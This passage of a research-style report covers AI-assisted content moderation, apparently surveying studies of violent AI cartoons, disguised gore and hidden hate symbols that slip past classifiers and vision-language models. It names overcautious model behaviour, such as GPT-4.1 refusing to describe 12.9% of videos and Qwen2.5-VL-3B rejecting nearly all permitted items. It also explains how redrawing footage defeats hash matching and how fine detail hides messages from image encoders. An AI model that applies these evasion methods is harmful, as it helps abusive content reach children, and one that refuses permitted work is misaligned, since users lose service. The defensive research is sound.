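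The last test is the most relevant to children's videos. Each case keeps the same picture and text but changes the stated audience (general or children) or the stated purpose, such as education. A model passes a case only if it gets every version right. If each case had two versions, random guessing would pass 25% of them, so 35.4% is a poor result.

Even when told that the audience was children, GPT-5.4, Gemini-3.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 were right only 63% to 70% of the time. They allowed some harmful items and rejected some acceptable ones. They did about equally badly with a general audience. The models did not have to infer the audience from a cartoon style or a title, so disguise was not involved. When a model allows a violent cartoon, there is therefore a serious possibility that it applied the rules badly, rather than that the cartoon's appearance misled it.

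Some small models seemed much better at protecting children. Qwen2.5-VL-3B was right in 100% of the cases meant for children, but it rejected nearly everything. Across all audiences, it approved only 2.3% of the items that the rules allowed. A strict filter might be acceptable in a children's app, but this one would leave almost nothing to watch.

Training a model specifically for safety did not solve the problem either. LLaVAGuard-7B had the highest score for recognising forbidden content, 83.7, but scored only 35.9 on conditions about purpose. A model like that would probably detect the needle in a cartoon about vaccination but fail to identify why it is there.

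Lu and colleagues also gave the models a breakdown of each policy into its separate conditions. On the third test, this raised scores by at most 5.5 points and lowered GPT-5.4's by 3.8. Expert rules produced large gains on CAVSR, but those rules identified the risks and their boundaries, which may have been new information for the model. Lu and colleagues' models already had the text of the policy, and the breakdown only reorganised it. Writing down what counts as harm seems to help much more than explaining the logic of the rules in more detail.

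### When the characters change

Neither CAVSR nor RuleSafe-VL directly tests the prediction that makers will change how their videos look once a platform blocks the old look, since both use a fixed collection. CAVSR's labels describe effects on a child and don't depend on particular characters, so replacing Elsa with a Minion would plausibly affect a model that applies them less than it would affect a classifier trained on Elsa videos, but this hasn't been tested.

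*UNIVID* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ByteDance, which created TikTok, has replaced over 1,000 separate classifiers on its short-video platform with a system built around one vision-language model. The model writes a short paragraph about each video that emphasizes possible violations. A filter combines this paragraph with the title, on-screen text and other signals to select risky videos. A smaller version of the model then decides whether they break a rule. To catch violations it misses, another version compares each video with the three most similar cases from about 100,000 past violations.

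Describing a video in words before judging it could make a disguise less effective, because a sentence about someone injecting a crying pig is alarming even if the pig is Peppa. This only works if the description mentions the injection. On ByteDance's own test, the model's descriptions included only 54% of the events that broke a rule. Gemini-2.5-Pro's descriptions included 55%, at about 19 times the cost, and GPT-4.1's included 36%.

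GPT-4.1 did badly partly because it refused to describe 12.9% of the videos. Google's safety system similarly blocked about 1.1% of Saffari and Pierri's inputs, most often those found through searches for nudity. In these cases the model produces no result because the harmful content is obvious, whereas in the mimicry pattern the content looks harmless. A platform can handle these cases by sending every refusal to a human reviewer.

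In simulated tests, ByteDance's new system cut the share of views that went to undetected violations from 0.255% to 0.146%. It also made fewer mistaken decisions against harmless videos. However, a harmless appearance could keep a video's score too low for the first filter to pass it on. When the filter also used signals from the new model, its recall rose from 33.3% to 59.8% on widely viewed violations that had previously got through. Those violations may include disguised videos, but Yang and colleagues did not separate them from the rest.

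For new trends, the system trains a small extra classifier on fewer than 50 examples. In a simulated test on dangerous behaviour in schools, signals from this classifier raised recall from 56.7% to 86.7%. If makers kept the injections but replaced Elsa with characters from Among Us, a few dozen examples might be enough for the system to detect the new videos. But the test covered only one trend, which had no obvious disguise, and someone must notice a trend and label examples before the classifier can be trained.

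TikTok has automated part of that earlier work. *When Rules Fall Short* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that first checks whether a video is objectionable on general principles, then whether a written policy already covers it. The agent groups objectionable videos that no policy covers into variants of known problems and new ones, and drafts policy changes for people to review. This cut the average time to update a policy from 25.8 days to 7.7.

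Yu and colleagues describe a trick that fell outside TikTok's policy when its wording changed. The policy already covered tricks that push viewers to like or follow an account, but not a new version that used stickers with "#teamwork". Yu and colleagues don't claim that users make such changes on purpose, so this is weak evidence of deliberate evasion. It does show the advantage of rules that describe what happens, such as a rule against cartoon characters injecting needles, which needs no update when the characters change.

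Yu and colleagues' other main example is AI-generated food that morphs into human-like forms, often with eating noises. It got through because no category in the existing rules covered it. The agent may help with both problems, but the only evidence from live use is for clickbait, where views of videos with new problems fell by 14.9%. They reported no such figure for disturbing videos. The system also analyses only eight evenly spaced frames per video, which they acknowledge can miss brief details.

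Even in 7.7 days, one person can make dozens more AI cartoons. After that, people still have to label videos under the new policy and retrain the classifiers.

A vision-language model that applies the written policy directly could skip that last step. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared models guided by written policies with models guided by labelled examples, using material from the social network Bluesky. Both approaches outperformed existing moderation systems, and the written policies seemed easier to use at the scale of a platform. The experiment did not test policies that change over time, so it is unclear how well a model would apply a new rule.

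## Violent AI videos on TikTok, Instagram and Facebook, disguised and undisguised

In December 2024, people on TikTok began sharing videos that looked like clips from a Minions film but had started as real footage, often of a murder, which someone had used AI to redraw. The Minions who die in these videos stand in for people who really died. Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of memes, describes them in *Minion AI Gore Videos* (2024), an entry dated 17 December. The Minion who ate a child in WIRED's later report was invented rather than redrawn from real footage.

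404 Media's *‘Minion Gore’ Videos Use AI to Post Murder* reported that people made Minion gore videos with Runway, a commercial AI video generator, and posted them to YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and X. The platforms removed many of the videos, but typically after thousands of views. The platforms had not detected some extremely violent ones until 404 Media asked for comment.

The makers' reasons for using Minions are unclear. Some may have wanted to get murder footage past moderators. But the contrast between a Minion and a murder is also a crude joke, which they might have wanted to make even if there were no filter.

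404 Media wrote that the method "appears to make it harder" for platforms to moderate such footage. This is plausible, but a few thousand views before removal is weak evidence for it, because undisguised violent footage can get as many. In 2024 an American man posted a YouTube video of himself holding up a severed head. It stayed up for over five hours and drew roughly 5,000 views, according to Media Matters, a group that monitors American media. Copies and related deepfakes then drew millions of views on TikTok. The comparison is loose, since that killing was national news and people went looking for the video. 404 Media also reported view counts for the Minion videos but not how long they typically stayed up.

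### Fingerprints and classifiers

Redrawing every frame defeats hash matching because the new file is no longer a close copy of the fingerprinted original. This advantage should last only until somebody finds the redrawn version, since the platform can then fingerprint that too and block unaltered reposts. A case from 2026 suggests that platforms don't always do so. Tell MAMA, a British organisation that records anti-Muslim hate, investigated footage of the 2019 attacks on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in which a white supremacist murdered 51 people. Someone had made the footage look like a popular video game. The clip seemed to come from a TikTok account in Brazil that had also posted animated versions of other real killings. TikTok removed the Christchurch clip but left other such videos on the account.

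A neo-Nazi account on X had meanwhile posted the clip five times, once in October 2025 and four times in 2026, with the Brazilian maker's watermark still on it. X could have matched the later posts to the first, even if it couldn't have matched the first to the original footage. When Tell MAMA reported the posts, X refused in automated replies to withhold them. Its support team then reversed the decision and blocked them in the United Kingdom. The posts openly encouraged attacks on mosques, so the clip's resemblance to a game does little to explain why X first refused.

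A classifier doesn't need a stored copy, but redrawing could mislead it in two ways. The cartoon style adds harmless cues, as the nursery-rhyme titles did in Elsagate. Redrawing can also make the violence harder to detect, because a classifier that has learned what real wounds look like may not recognise one on a smooth yellow creature.

The two effects multiply. Suppose again that 1% of uploads are harmful and that the system blocks anything it scores above 10%. If a realistic wound is 200 times as common in harmful videos as in harmless ones, the original footage scores about 67%. A cartoon style that is one fifth as common in harmful videos as in harmless ones lowers the score to 29%, which the system still blocks. But if redrawing also cuts the wound's ratio from 200 to 20, the score falls to about 4% and the video gets through.

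Only the first effect is disguise in the Elsagate sense. In the second, the filter fails to recognise drawn violence, and it would also fail if the animation had a grim, adult style. Training the filter on examples of drawn wounds could fix this even if it still treated friendly characters as a sign that a video is safe.

These videos also provide matched pairs of original footage and Minion versions, which the Elsagate studies lacked. A platform could score both with the same classifier, then score a version in a less friendly style to separate the effect of the friendly look from the effect of restyling the footage at all. No platform seems to have published such a test.

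The company that runs the video tool can detect real murder footage more easily than the platforms can, because the user has to give it the footage before the tool redraws it. The frames still look like the fingerprinted originals at that point, so hash matching could catch well-known murder videos, though not footage that is new or uncatalogued.

### Cartoon fruit and the Carrot State

By August 2026, TikTok also had a genre in which fruit and vegetables with faces torture and kill one another. *Fruit, Vegetable, and Brain Rot* (Pugnana, 2026), written for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, a research network, describes the genre. It is a violent offshoot of AI soap operas in which fruit characters fall in love, cheat and quarrel. Brightly coloured, Pixar-style characters attack each other with guns and axes until organs come out.

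Some of the videos seem to imitate real groups. In one, a carrot kills a potato with a saw, in the manner of a Mexican drug cartel. A user commented on a similar video that "AI learnt from the cartel". Another video opens like an official Islamic State video and ends with a carrot making a potato explode. A "Carrot Khalifah" promises an army that "the Carrot State will rise again", which echoes an Islamic State slogan. One account's profile referred to Atomwaffen Division, a neo-Nazi terrorist organisation.

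Pugnana wrote that these cartoons let users get around TikTok's rules "perhaps because the videos appear innocuous". The study offers no further evidence for this explanation. Its examples came from monitoring the platform, and it gives no figures for how many such videos TikTok removed or missed. Showing that the use of fruit helped users get around the rules would also require those figures for equally gory cartoons about people.

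Several of the examples were poorly disguised. Both Islamic State imitations carried hashtags that the group's supporters use to spread propaganda on TikTok. Users commenting on the far-right posts mentioned the number of people killed in real shootings. A filter that took hashtags and comments as input had good evidence against these posts, even when they showed a cute carrot. The makers may have used the hashtags to reach an audience that would get the reference, just as the uploader of a fake PAW Patrol episode may have put "suicide" in the title to get clicks.

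The study recommends that moderators learn what the original propaganda looks like. This would help them spot imitations, because someone who has never seen an Islamic State video won't recognise a copy of its opening with a carrot in it. It wouldn't help with ordinary fruit gore, which doesn't copy any particular group.

### Drawn violence and filmed violence

Calling the fruit videos a disguised version of murder footage assumes that a drawing of violence does the same harm as a recording, which is sometimes true. A video of a real murder can shock the viewer, but it also humiliates the victim and may advertise the killer's cause. Redrawing the victim as a Minion probably reduces the shock, but most of the harm remains. The victim's family could still recognise the scene, and a terrorist attack presented as a game can still invite viewers to copy it.

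When the victim is a potato, there is no family to hurt, so any harm has to come from the sight of the violence or, in a few of the videos, a political message. That message is ambiguous, since "the Carrot State will rise again" could be mocking Islamic State. Pugnana accepts that committed extremists did not make these videos, but argues that they may lead young people towards extremist communities, partly because commenters say where the original material comes from. Pugnana also argues that absurd violence makes cruelty seem normal or funny. If that is right, the cartoon style adds to the harm as well as hiding it. But the study didn't measure any effect on viewers, and young people have watched violent cartoons for generations.

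The Minion videos fit the mimicry pattern much better than the fruit videos do. A screaming strawberry with its insides out is the same kind of harmful content as Elsagate when the viewer is a toddler, but it may just be a tasteless cartoon to an adult.

However, the Minion videos don't fit well with another prediction, that if disguise is the problem, a careful viewer should still see the harm. Anyone can see that a Minion dies, but nothing in the picture shows that the death was real. A human reviewer who doesn't know the original could therefore make the same mistake as the classifier.

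### Rules on violence that isn't real

Platforms' rules make the same distinction between drawing and footage. Meta's *Violent and Graphic Content*, which applies to Facebook, bans videos of people that show dismemberment, exposed organs, burning or throat-slitting outside a medical setting. If the people are fictional, Meta leaves the material up but limits it to adults. When fictional imagery "looks like or closely resembles a photograph or video of a real person", Meta restricts more kinds of content, such as a knife piercing the skin, but still only by age.

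Meta's rules on children are much stricter. Meta bans photos and videos that "depict real or non-real non-sexual child abuse regardless of sharing intent", except in certain kinds of art and entertainment. Its ban on sexual exploitation of children explicitly includes AI-generated content.

| Subject | Real footage | Fictional or AI-generated imagery |
|---|---|---|
| Severe gore | Meta removes videos | Adults only |
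| Physical abuse of a child | Meta removes it | Meta removes it, unless it comes from "real-world art, cartoons, movies or video games" |
| Sexual exploitation of a child | Meta removes it | Meta removes it |

An older version of TikTok's rules, quoted by Media Matters, prohibited "gory, gruesome, disturbing, or extremely violent content". A video of a carrot with an axe might fall under that wording, depending on whether a reviewer applies the word "gory" to vegetables.

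Meta's rule on gore doesn't mention real killings that someone has redrawn. Meta has to remove a video if the Minion in it counts as the person who died, but adults may watch it if the Minion counts as a fictional character. Some Minion videos could therefore stay on Facebook without a classifier error, so long as Meta kept them away from teenagers. Permissive rules are probably not the main explanation for what 404 Media found, since the platforms did remove many of the videos. But a moderator with a few seconds to decide could easily have made the wrong choice.

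### Beatings on Facebook

In 2026, the technology news site Futurism found undisguised AI-generated videos of child abuse on Facebook. *Facebook Is Hosting Huge Numbers of Horrifying AI-Generated Videos* (Christian, 2026) describes accounts devoted to scenes in which adults beat, burn, starve and cage small children. In one, a girl with a bruised face begs a woman to hit her instead of a younger child. The videos had no cartoon characters or nursery rhymes that might lead a classifier to treat them as harmless.

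Meta removed one of the worst accounts while Futurism was reporting the story, but after publication the account came back with all its videos. Meta said it was looking into this, and the account disappeared again. In October, *Meta Is Refusing to Remove AI-Generated Facebook Videos of Graphic Child Abuse* (Christian, 2026) reported that Futurism had sent Meta 19 more accounts of the same kind, and that all 19 were still live more than 24 hours later.

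Meta's written rules forbid these videos. Meta also states in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* that it removes physical abuse of children whatever the context or the motive for sharing it. The only exception that might apply is the one for cartoons and movies. A photorealistic AI-generated clip isn't "from" a film in the ordinary sense, but a lenient reviewer could treat it as a short drama. Something like this may have happened, because Christian wrote that Meta gave reasons why the videos were acceptable.

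In other cases the rules are unclear. Wilkins (2026), in *Meta Won't Say If It Violates Its Policies to Upload AI-Generated Videos*, described clips of sobbing children who beg viewers for likes and follows so that the police won't arrest them. Nobody hits the children, so the ban on physical abuse may not apply. Meta wouldn't tell Futurism whether the videos broke its rules.

### The coaches

In November 2026, *Meta Is Refusing to Remove AI-Generated Videos of Coaches* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) described many Facebook accounts that posted AI videos of older male coaches touching young female athletes inappropriately. The videos were nearly photorealistic and gave no ages, but some of the athletes looked like teenagers. Users reported the videos, but Meta did not take them down. Meta first said that the videos broke none of its standards, then changed its position when Futurism asked again.

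These videos are a little closer to the mimicry pattern than the beatings are. Coaches sometimes touch athletes to correct a position, and the athletes in the clips smile as though nothing were wrong, so a classifier could mistake the milder ones for training videos. But Harrison Dupré described others as obviously abusive, and users had recognised the problem and reported it before Meta's refusal.

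The athletes' uncertain ages could have affected the decision. If they are children, Meta's ban on sexual exploitation applies, and it covers AI-generated people. If they are adults, Meta's *Adult Sexual Exploitation* policy applies, which bans imagery of non-consensual sexual touching but makes an exception for some real-world art about people who don't exist. A reviewer who took the athletes for adults and their smiles for consent might have found no violation. This is a guess about Meta's reasoning, but it would explain how a company with such strict written rules could reach that decision. The smiles would then have been a sort of disguise that misled the reviewer, which is different from a surface appearance that lowers a classifier's score.

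Meta didn't need a better classifier to change its mind. A second question from a journalist was enough.

### Ignored reports and weak filters

The Facebook cases are hard to blame on a harmless appearance or on classifiers alone, because Meta left videos up after people had pointed them out. A classifier may well have missed the beatings when they were first posted, though nobody outside Meta knows what scores they got. But Meta didn't need a classifier to act on a news site's list of 19 accounts.

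Reviews may simply have been slow. Twenty-four hours is not long to check 19 accounts properly, although a company with over 15,000 reviewers could presumably manage it. Slowness can't explain why the first account came back or why Meta said the coach videos broke no rule. Those problems came from decisions Meta had already made.

Meta's Oversight Board, a body that the company set up to review its decisions, has found reports that went nowhere. In one case, an AI-generated video claimed to show heavy damage to buildings in Haifa, Israel. It drew more than 700,000 views, and according to the Oversight Board, Meta reviewed none of the reports that six users made. (Meta later said that the post did not violate its rule on misinformation, so reviewing the reports might not have changed anything.)

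The other case involved a fake video of a Scottish councillor making an inflammatory remark about refugees. This video did look convincingly like a real politician speaking. The councillor told Meta it was fake, and another user also reported it, but Meta's systems did not quickly send it to a human reviewer, and it stayed up. In September 2026 the board ordered Meta to remove it and called the company's safeguards against deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate", according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed, Calls Meta's Safeguards Inadequate* (2026).

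Filters also miss undisguised material. A YouTube channel called Woman Shot A.I posted only AI-generated videos of women being shot. 404 Media's *AI-Generated YouTube Channel Uploaded Nothing But Videos of Women Being Shot* reported that the clips carried a visible watermark from Veo, a video generator made by YouTube's owner, Google. YouTube removed the channel after 404 Media asked about it. A text classifier should have sent the channel to a reviewer based on its name alone.

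Advertising offers a clearer test because the rules are strict and Meta applies additional restrictions to paid posts. The Straits Times' *Meta ran over 300 ads with suspected AI child abuse, NGO says* (2026) reports on an investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, a non-profit, which found that Meta had run more than 300 advertisements in 2026 with suspected AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Many were for apps that produce fake nude images. The ads reached over 29,000 people. Meta had removed about half of them by 1 September, and it removed the rest after hearing about them. The ads violated both Meta's policies and American law, so they ran because the screening failed, not because the rules were permissive.

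The "about half" figure leaves out ads that Meta blocked before they ran and any that the project didn't find, so it doesn't measure recall. But poor results on undisguised material do limit how much a disguise can matter. A perfect disguise could lower recall by 90 percentage points for a filter that catches 90% of undisguised videos, but by only 20 points for one that catches 20%. In the second case, a platform would gain more from finding out why the filter misses the other 80%. Nobody has published the share of undisguised violent AI videos that filters catch on Facebook, Instagram or TikTok. The undisguised cases make a high share hard to believe, at least for Facebook, though journalists look for failures and rarely write about videos that a filter caught.

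Meta could lower its thresholds for removing content, but it already removes some things wrongly. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported that its automated systems were deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts in error, and that people who appealed often faced another automated system. Better review of user reports wouldn't add to those mistakes, because a competent person needs only a few seconds to confirm that a reported video shows a man beating a child.

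## Hate symbols hidden in AI-generated pictures

In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested moderation models on AI-generated pictures that look like ordinary scenes but contain a hate word or symbol as one large shape. In one, a misogynist symbol runs through a picture of a damaged building. They also showed the same models each word or symbol on its own. The team made the pictures for the study, though people had already spread similar ones online. Nobody has published this kind of comparison for violent AI videos.

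The study used 23 slurs and slogans and 39 images of symbols such as the swastika. Three team members looked at each picture and decided by majority whether the message was visible. They saw it at once in 1,031 pictures. In another 540 they saw it only after the picture had been altered, for example by blurring or shrinking it. They dropped 289 pictures in which the message was incomplete or unrecognisable, which left 1,571. All of these are hateful, so the "accuracy" the study reports is recall.

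### Plain and hidden messages

Q16, an open-source classifier for inappropriate images, flagged 70% of the plain words but only 21% of the pictures that hid them. Its detection rate for symbols fell from 85% to 25%. For the safety checker built into the image generator Stable Diffusion, the rate for words fell from 65% to 3%. There were only 23 plain words, so each one moves these scores by about four points, but the drops are far too large for that to explain them. Both classifiers flagged most of the plain words, so hiding the words must have caused the failures.

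OpenAI's moderation model missed nearly all the hidden words and symbols, but it also caught only 4% of the plain words (one of 23) and 3% of the plain symbols. Google's SafeSearch and one of two Microsoft services caught none of the plain words. Because these three systems missed nearly all the plain words, their failures on hidden words provide very little evidence about the effect of disguise.

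OpenAI's model probably scored low because it didn't check images for hate. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* introduced the model as accepting both text and images and covering categories such as hate, violence and self-harm. But according to the AI vendor EvoLink, at launch it checked images only for violence, self-harm and most sexual content, and the other categories worked only on text. If so, it would miss a swastika with or without a scene around it.

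The vision-language models did much better on plain messages and just as badly on hidden ones. Google's Gemini 2 recognised 87% of the plain words and 90% of the plain symbols as hateful, but only 3% and 4% of the hidden ones. GPT-4o recognised all the plain messages, but only 2% of the hidden words and 3% of the hidden symbols. Gemini 2's results are better evidence, because GPT-4o's perfect score on the plain messages doesn't show how accurate it is. The team had used GPT-4o to choose those messages and had thrown out eight candidates that it didn't classify as hateful.

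Even Q16's rates of 21% and 25% may overstate how well it detects hidden hate messages. Qu and colleagues also tested the models on pictures that hid a harmless digit, and Q16 flagged 17% of those. It may therefore have flagged many of the hateful pictures for reasons unrelated to the hate message.

### Pictures that people saw at once

The 1,031 pictures in which people saw the message straight away are closer to Elsagate, where adults could easily see the harm. Even people missed the message at first in the other 540, so a human moderator might well approve them. Most users scrolling past might well miss the message too, which limits the harm unless somebody tells them to squint to see it.

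The table shows the percentage that each model caught:

| Model | Words: plain | Words: seen at once | Words: seen after altering | Symbols: plain | Symbols: seen at once | Symbols: seen after altering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 70 | 23 | 19 | 85 | 26 | 19 |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 65 | 7 | 1 | 23 | 4 | 1 |
| Microsoft's multimodal service | 22 | 0 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
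| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 0 | 100 | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 2 | 87 | 7 | 0 | 90 | 5 | 0 |

Leaving out the pictures that people found difficult barely raises recall. Gemini 2 still missed 93% of the hidden words that the annotators saw immediately. So the first two predictions of the Elsagate comparison hold here: the harmless surface lowers recall, and people still see the harm.

"At once" needs a caveat, because the annotators knew which messages to look for. A moderator who didn't know them would probably miss more. In *SMSP*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked ten people to read ordinary letters, digits and Chinese characters hidden in pictures. With unlimited time, all ten squinted or moved back from the screen, and they read about 99% correctly. When each picture appeared for only one second, they read 60% correctly.

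These pictures are also a cleaner test than the Elsagate metadata studies, because every model received the whole picture, harmful part included.

### Fine detail and large shapes

As with the Minion videos, the harmless scene could either outweigh the evidence of harm or stop the classifier from recognising it.

The hidden digits help to separate the two. Qu and colleagues asked the vision-language models to say what was hidden in 260 pictures with hidden digits. GPT-4o got 7% right and Gemini 2 got about 10%, the best score of the nine models. The models failed because they couldn't read the digits, not because the scene outweighed evidence of harm, since a digit isn't harmful.

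Tu and colleagues' results point the same way. They hid characters in realistic scenes but also in meaningless textures, such as stripes and random noise:

| Model | Plain characters | Hidden in a scene | Hidden in a texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89% | 3% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 5% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 4% | 1% |

A field of stripes hid the characters nearly as well as a pleasant landscape did, so a busy background is enough, whether or not it looks innocent. This differs from cases where a nursery-rhyme title offsets a needle. The hateful pictures fit the definition of the mimicry pattern, and the scene does cause the failure, but mostly because it is detailed rather than because it is harmless.

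Qu and colleagues traced the problem to the image encoder, the part of a model that turns a picture into numbers. They examined CLIP, which is the encoder used in Q16, in Stable Diffusion's safety checker and in several of the vision-language models. CLIP gave similar numbers to pictures of the same scene, whatever hate message they contained. Those numbers were also closer to the ones for a description of the scene than to the ones for the text of the message. The team then mapped which parts of a picture CLIP linked to a given phrase. CLIP linked "truck" and "red bricks" to the right parts, but failed to do so for the name of the hidden symbol.

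They suggested that CLIP's training data contained few such pictures, that captions usually describe only the obvious subject, and that CLIP can't adjust its view as a person does by squinting. These are reasonable guesses, but the study didn't test them separately and had no access to the internals of the commercial models.

An experiment by Tu and colleagues gives the diagnosis firmer support. Nearly all of the encoder's strongest attention fell on the characters when they were plain, but about 60% did when they were hidden. The team then removed fine detail from the hidden-character pictures but kept the large shapes, and the share rose to 74%. Since nothing else changed, the fine detail must have been drawing attention away from the characters.

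But the encoder keeps some information about the shape. In *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared 500 pairs of pictures that differed only in whether they contained hidden text. They trained a very simple classifier on the encoder output of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that anyone can download. The classifier scored 0.96 to 0.98 at detecting whether text was present, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It was much worse at identifying the character, scoring at most 0.72 for Chinese and 0.61 for Latin letters.

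So the model can output that a picture has no text even though its encoder contains good evidence of text. A platform might use that evidence to send suspicious pictures to human reviewers, who can read the text. Nobody has tested this on ordinary uploads, where even a small rate of false alarms would create a lot of work.

### Models from 2026

GPT-4o and Gemini 2 are old models by now, but newer ones have the same weakness. In August 2026, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ArmorOCR*, tested models on several kinds of text that people can read and models often can't. On text fused into AI-generated scenes, GPT-5.1 and Kimi-K3 answered 6% of the questions correctly, GLM 5.3 Flash 11% and Gemini 3 Flash 17%. (The scores imply that there were only 35 such questions.)

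The best recent evidence comes from Peng and colleagues, who published their results in October. Their 1,076 pictures came from a real moderation pipeline. Most were profile photos with web addresses, contact details or slogans hidden in them. The score measures how closely a model's transcription matches the correct text, and 100 is perfect:

| Reader | Score |
|---|---|
| People | 98.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24.4 |
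| Claude Opus 5 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.3 |

Most of this text was advertising rather than hate, and nearly all the pictures mixed Chinese characters with Latin letters. The test also measured whether models could read the hidden text, not whether they could moderate it. But a model that can't read a hidden web address is unlikely to do much better with a hidden slur. The scores don't show what share of such uploads gets through, because the collection was built from cases that had caused trouble.

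The motive is also clearer here than in Elsagate. An advertiser gains nothing from making a web address harder for customers to read, so the obvious reason to do it is to evade a filter.

### Blurring the picture

If fine detail is the problem, removing it should help. Qu and colleagues tried a range of simple changes to the pictures and got the best results by blurring them and then increasing the contrast. Without further training on hate symbols, GPT-4o's recall rose from 3% to 70%, and Q16's from 21% to 82%. Tu and colleagues later tried the same treatment on some of Qu's pictures, and the recall of a newer small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, rose from 4% to 64%.

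These gains would be less impressive if blurring also made the models flag more harmless pictures, but Qu and colleagues measured false alarms only before blurring. In *Now You See the Hate*, Chen and Soydaner (2026) tested filters on Qu's pictures together with hidden digits. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful pictures caught and the share of harmless ones passed, where guessing scores 50%. No single fixed filter scored above about 60%, partly because the filters that revealed more hate also caused more false alarms. Their system was built on CLIP, so GPT-4o might do better.

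Blurring also makes ordinary pictures harder for models to read. In Tu and colleagues' tests, the blur-and-contrast treatment cut accuracy on general questions about images from 71% to 24%, and GPT-5.2's accuracy on small, plain characters from 99% to 1%. A platform that blurred every upload would catch more hidden slurs but miss those typed in small letters.

To remedy this, Tu and colleagues gave the model the original picture as well as three copies, each filtered and shrunk by a different amount. Qwen3-VL-8B then recognised 71% of the hidden hate messages, and accuracy on the general questions fell only to 68%. The model had to process nearly three times as much input, and each picture took 1.4 seconds instead of 1.1.

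How well this works depends on the model. With the same four pictures, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 70% of the hate messages but GPT-5.2 only 27%. Peng and colleagues found an even wider split when they replaced each picture with a copy shrunk to 40 by 40 pixels, which makes the text easier for people to read. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 18 to 45. Two of the strongest models of 2026 did worse with the smaller copies, with Claude Opus 5 falling from 22 to 11 and GPT-6 Astra from 8 to 6.

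### Training models to see the shape

Qu and colleagues also retrained CLIP on hateful pictures and an equal number of harmless ones with hidden objects or digits. The best version had a recall of 95% and a precision of 93%, which implies that it flagged about 7% of the harmless pictures. That rate is tolerable when half the pictures are hateful, but the share may be much lower in practice because hidden patterns are also a popular form of digital art. If one in a hundred such pictures were hateful, only about 12% of the flags would be correct. Qu and colleagues warn that their collection may be too small to train a classifier reliably.

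Chen and Soydaner's system makes seven versions of each picture, including blurred and high-contrast ones, and learns which to rely on. It compares these versions with a library of known hate words and symbols. It reached a balanced accuracy of 93%, catching 96% of the hateful pictures and wrongly flagging 9% of the pictures with hidden digits. Most of the hateful pictures it missed contained symbols, especially faint ones.

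The library has the same drawback as hash matching, because someone has to add a symbol before the system can recognize it. A platform can add new symbols without retraining the whole system, but the system performs worse on families of symbols that weren't in its training data.

Peng and colleagues trained a model to read the original picture without any extra copies. During training, a frozen copy of Qwen3.5-9B received the original picture, a shrunken version of it, and the correct text. The model in training received only the original and learned to match the frozen copy's predictions. Its score on the moderation pictures rose from 26.5 to 88.6, far above any of the large commercial models, but its score on a test of reading documents fell from 95.9 to 93.0. Ordinary training on the correct answers did worse on both tests, scoring 72.5 on the hidden text and 64.7 on the documents.

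This is the most promising fix so far, but when the hidden strokes were very faint, the trained model did no better than the original.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ControlTrace*, trained a small network to reconstruct the hidden shape as a separate picture, which a vision-language model then identifies. Their method recognised 45% of the faintest outlines of everyday objects, compared with 13% for Tu and colleagues' method, and added only 7 milliseconds per picture. The two methods were about equal overall on hidden words.

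Both kinds of training can fail on unfamiliar pictures. Cao and colleagues' trained model answered 83% of the questions about fused text in their own collection but read only 8% of the AI-made illusions in another collection. Liu and colleagues' network did worse than Tu and colleagues' filters on pictures from some other image generators, and in one case its accuracy was 5%. A platform that relied on such a model would have to keep collecting new examples and retraining it as image generators change.

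## Filters inside image and video generators

The company that runs an image or video generator can block a harmful picture before anyone posts it. The mimicry pattern can appear even at that stage, when an innocently worded request produces a harmful picture or a pleasant picture carries a harmful message.

A filter on the prompt has to predict from the words what the generator will draw, while a filter on the output can check the result but may lack information about its purpose. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes video filters that scan frames, written descriptions of the scenes and transcripts of the audio. A filter that samples only some frames could miss a brief injury, and a transcript records a spoken threat but may leave out a scream.

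### A storybook picture of a hospital visit

Suppose someone asks for a storybook illustration of a rabbit getting an injection in hospital. The right decision depends on how the picture turns out and who will look at it:

| Stage | What the filter has | For an adult | For a three-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The words "storybook", "hospital" and "injection" | Allow | Allow, but check the picture |
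| Calm picture | A rabbit with a plaster and a smiling nurse | Allow | Allow |
| Frightening picture | A rabbit screaming as the needle goes in | Allow | Block |

A prompt filter that blocked the word "injection" would refuse parents who want to prepare a child for a vaccination. A more lenient one leaves the decision to the output filter, which can distinguish a calm rabbit from a terrified one but may have no information about the audience. The best clue to the audience is the word "storybook" in the prompt. In ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI uses a model trained to reason about the intent of a prompt as well as the rules. Such a model could treat "storybook" as a reason to be stricter or as a sign that the picture is harmless.

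Age limits solve only part of this. Sora 2 applied stricter thresholds to users who might be under 18 and barred anyone under 13, though Ekō's *OpenAI's Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist and harmful content* reports that teenagers on the app were still exposed to serious harm. These limits don't help when an adult generates a video that a three-year-old later watches. Under the rules for adults, the generator's filters are right to allow the screaming rabbit. If the adult then posts it with a nursery-rhyme title, the result is an Elsagate video.

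### OpenAI's own figures

To test Sora 2, OpenAI collected thousands of prompts from testers who were trying to get harmful videos out of it. It ran them through a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, graded the results and measured what the filters did with them:

| Category | Harmful videos blocked | Harmless videos wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 3.8% |
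| Sexual content with a real person's likeness | 98.4% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 3.0% |
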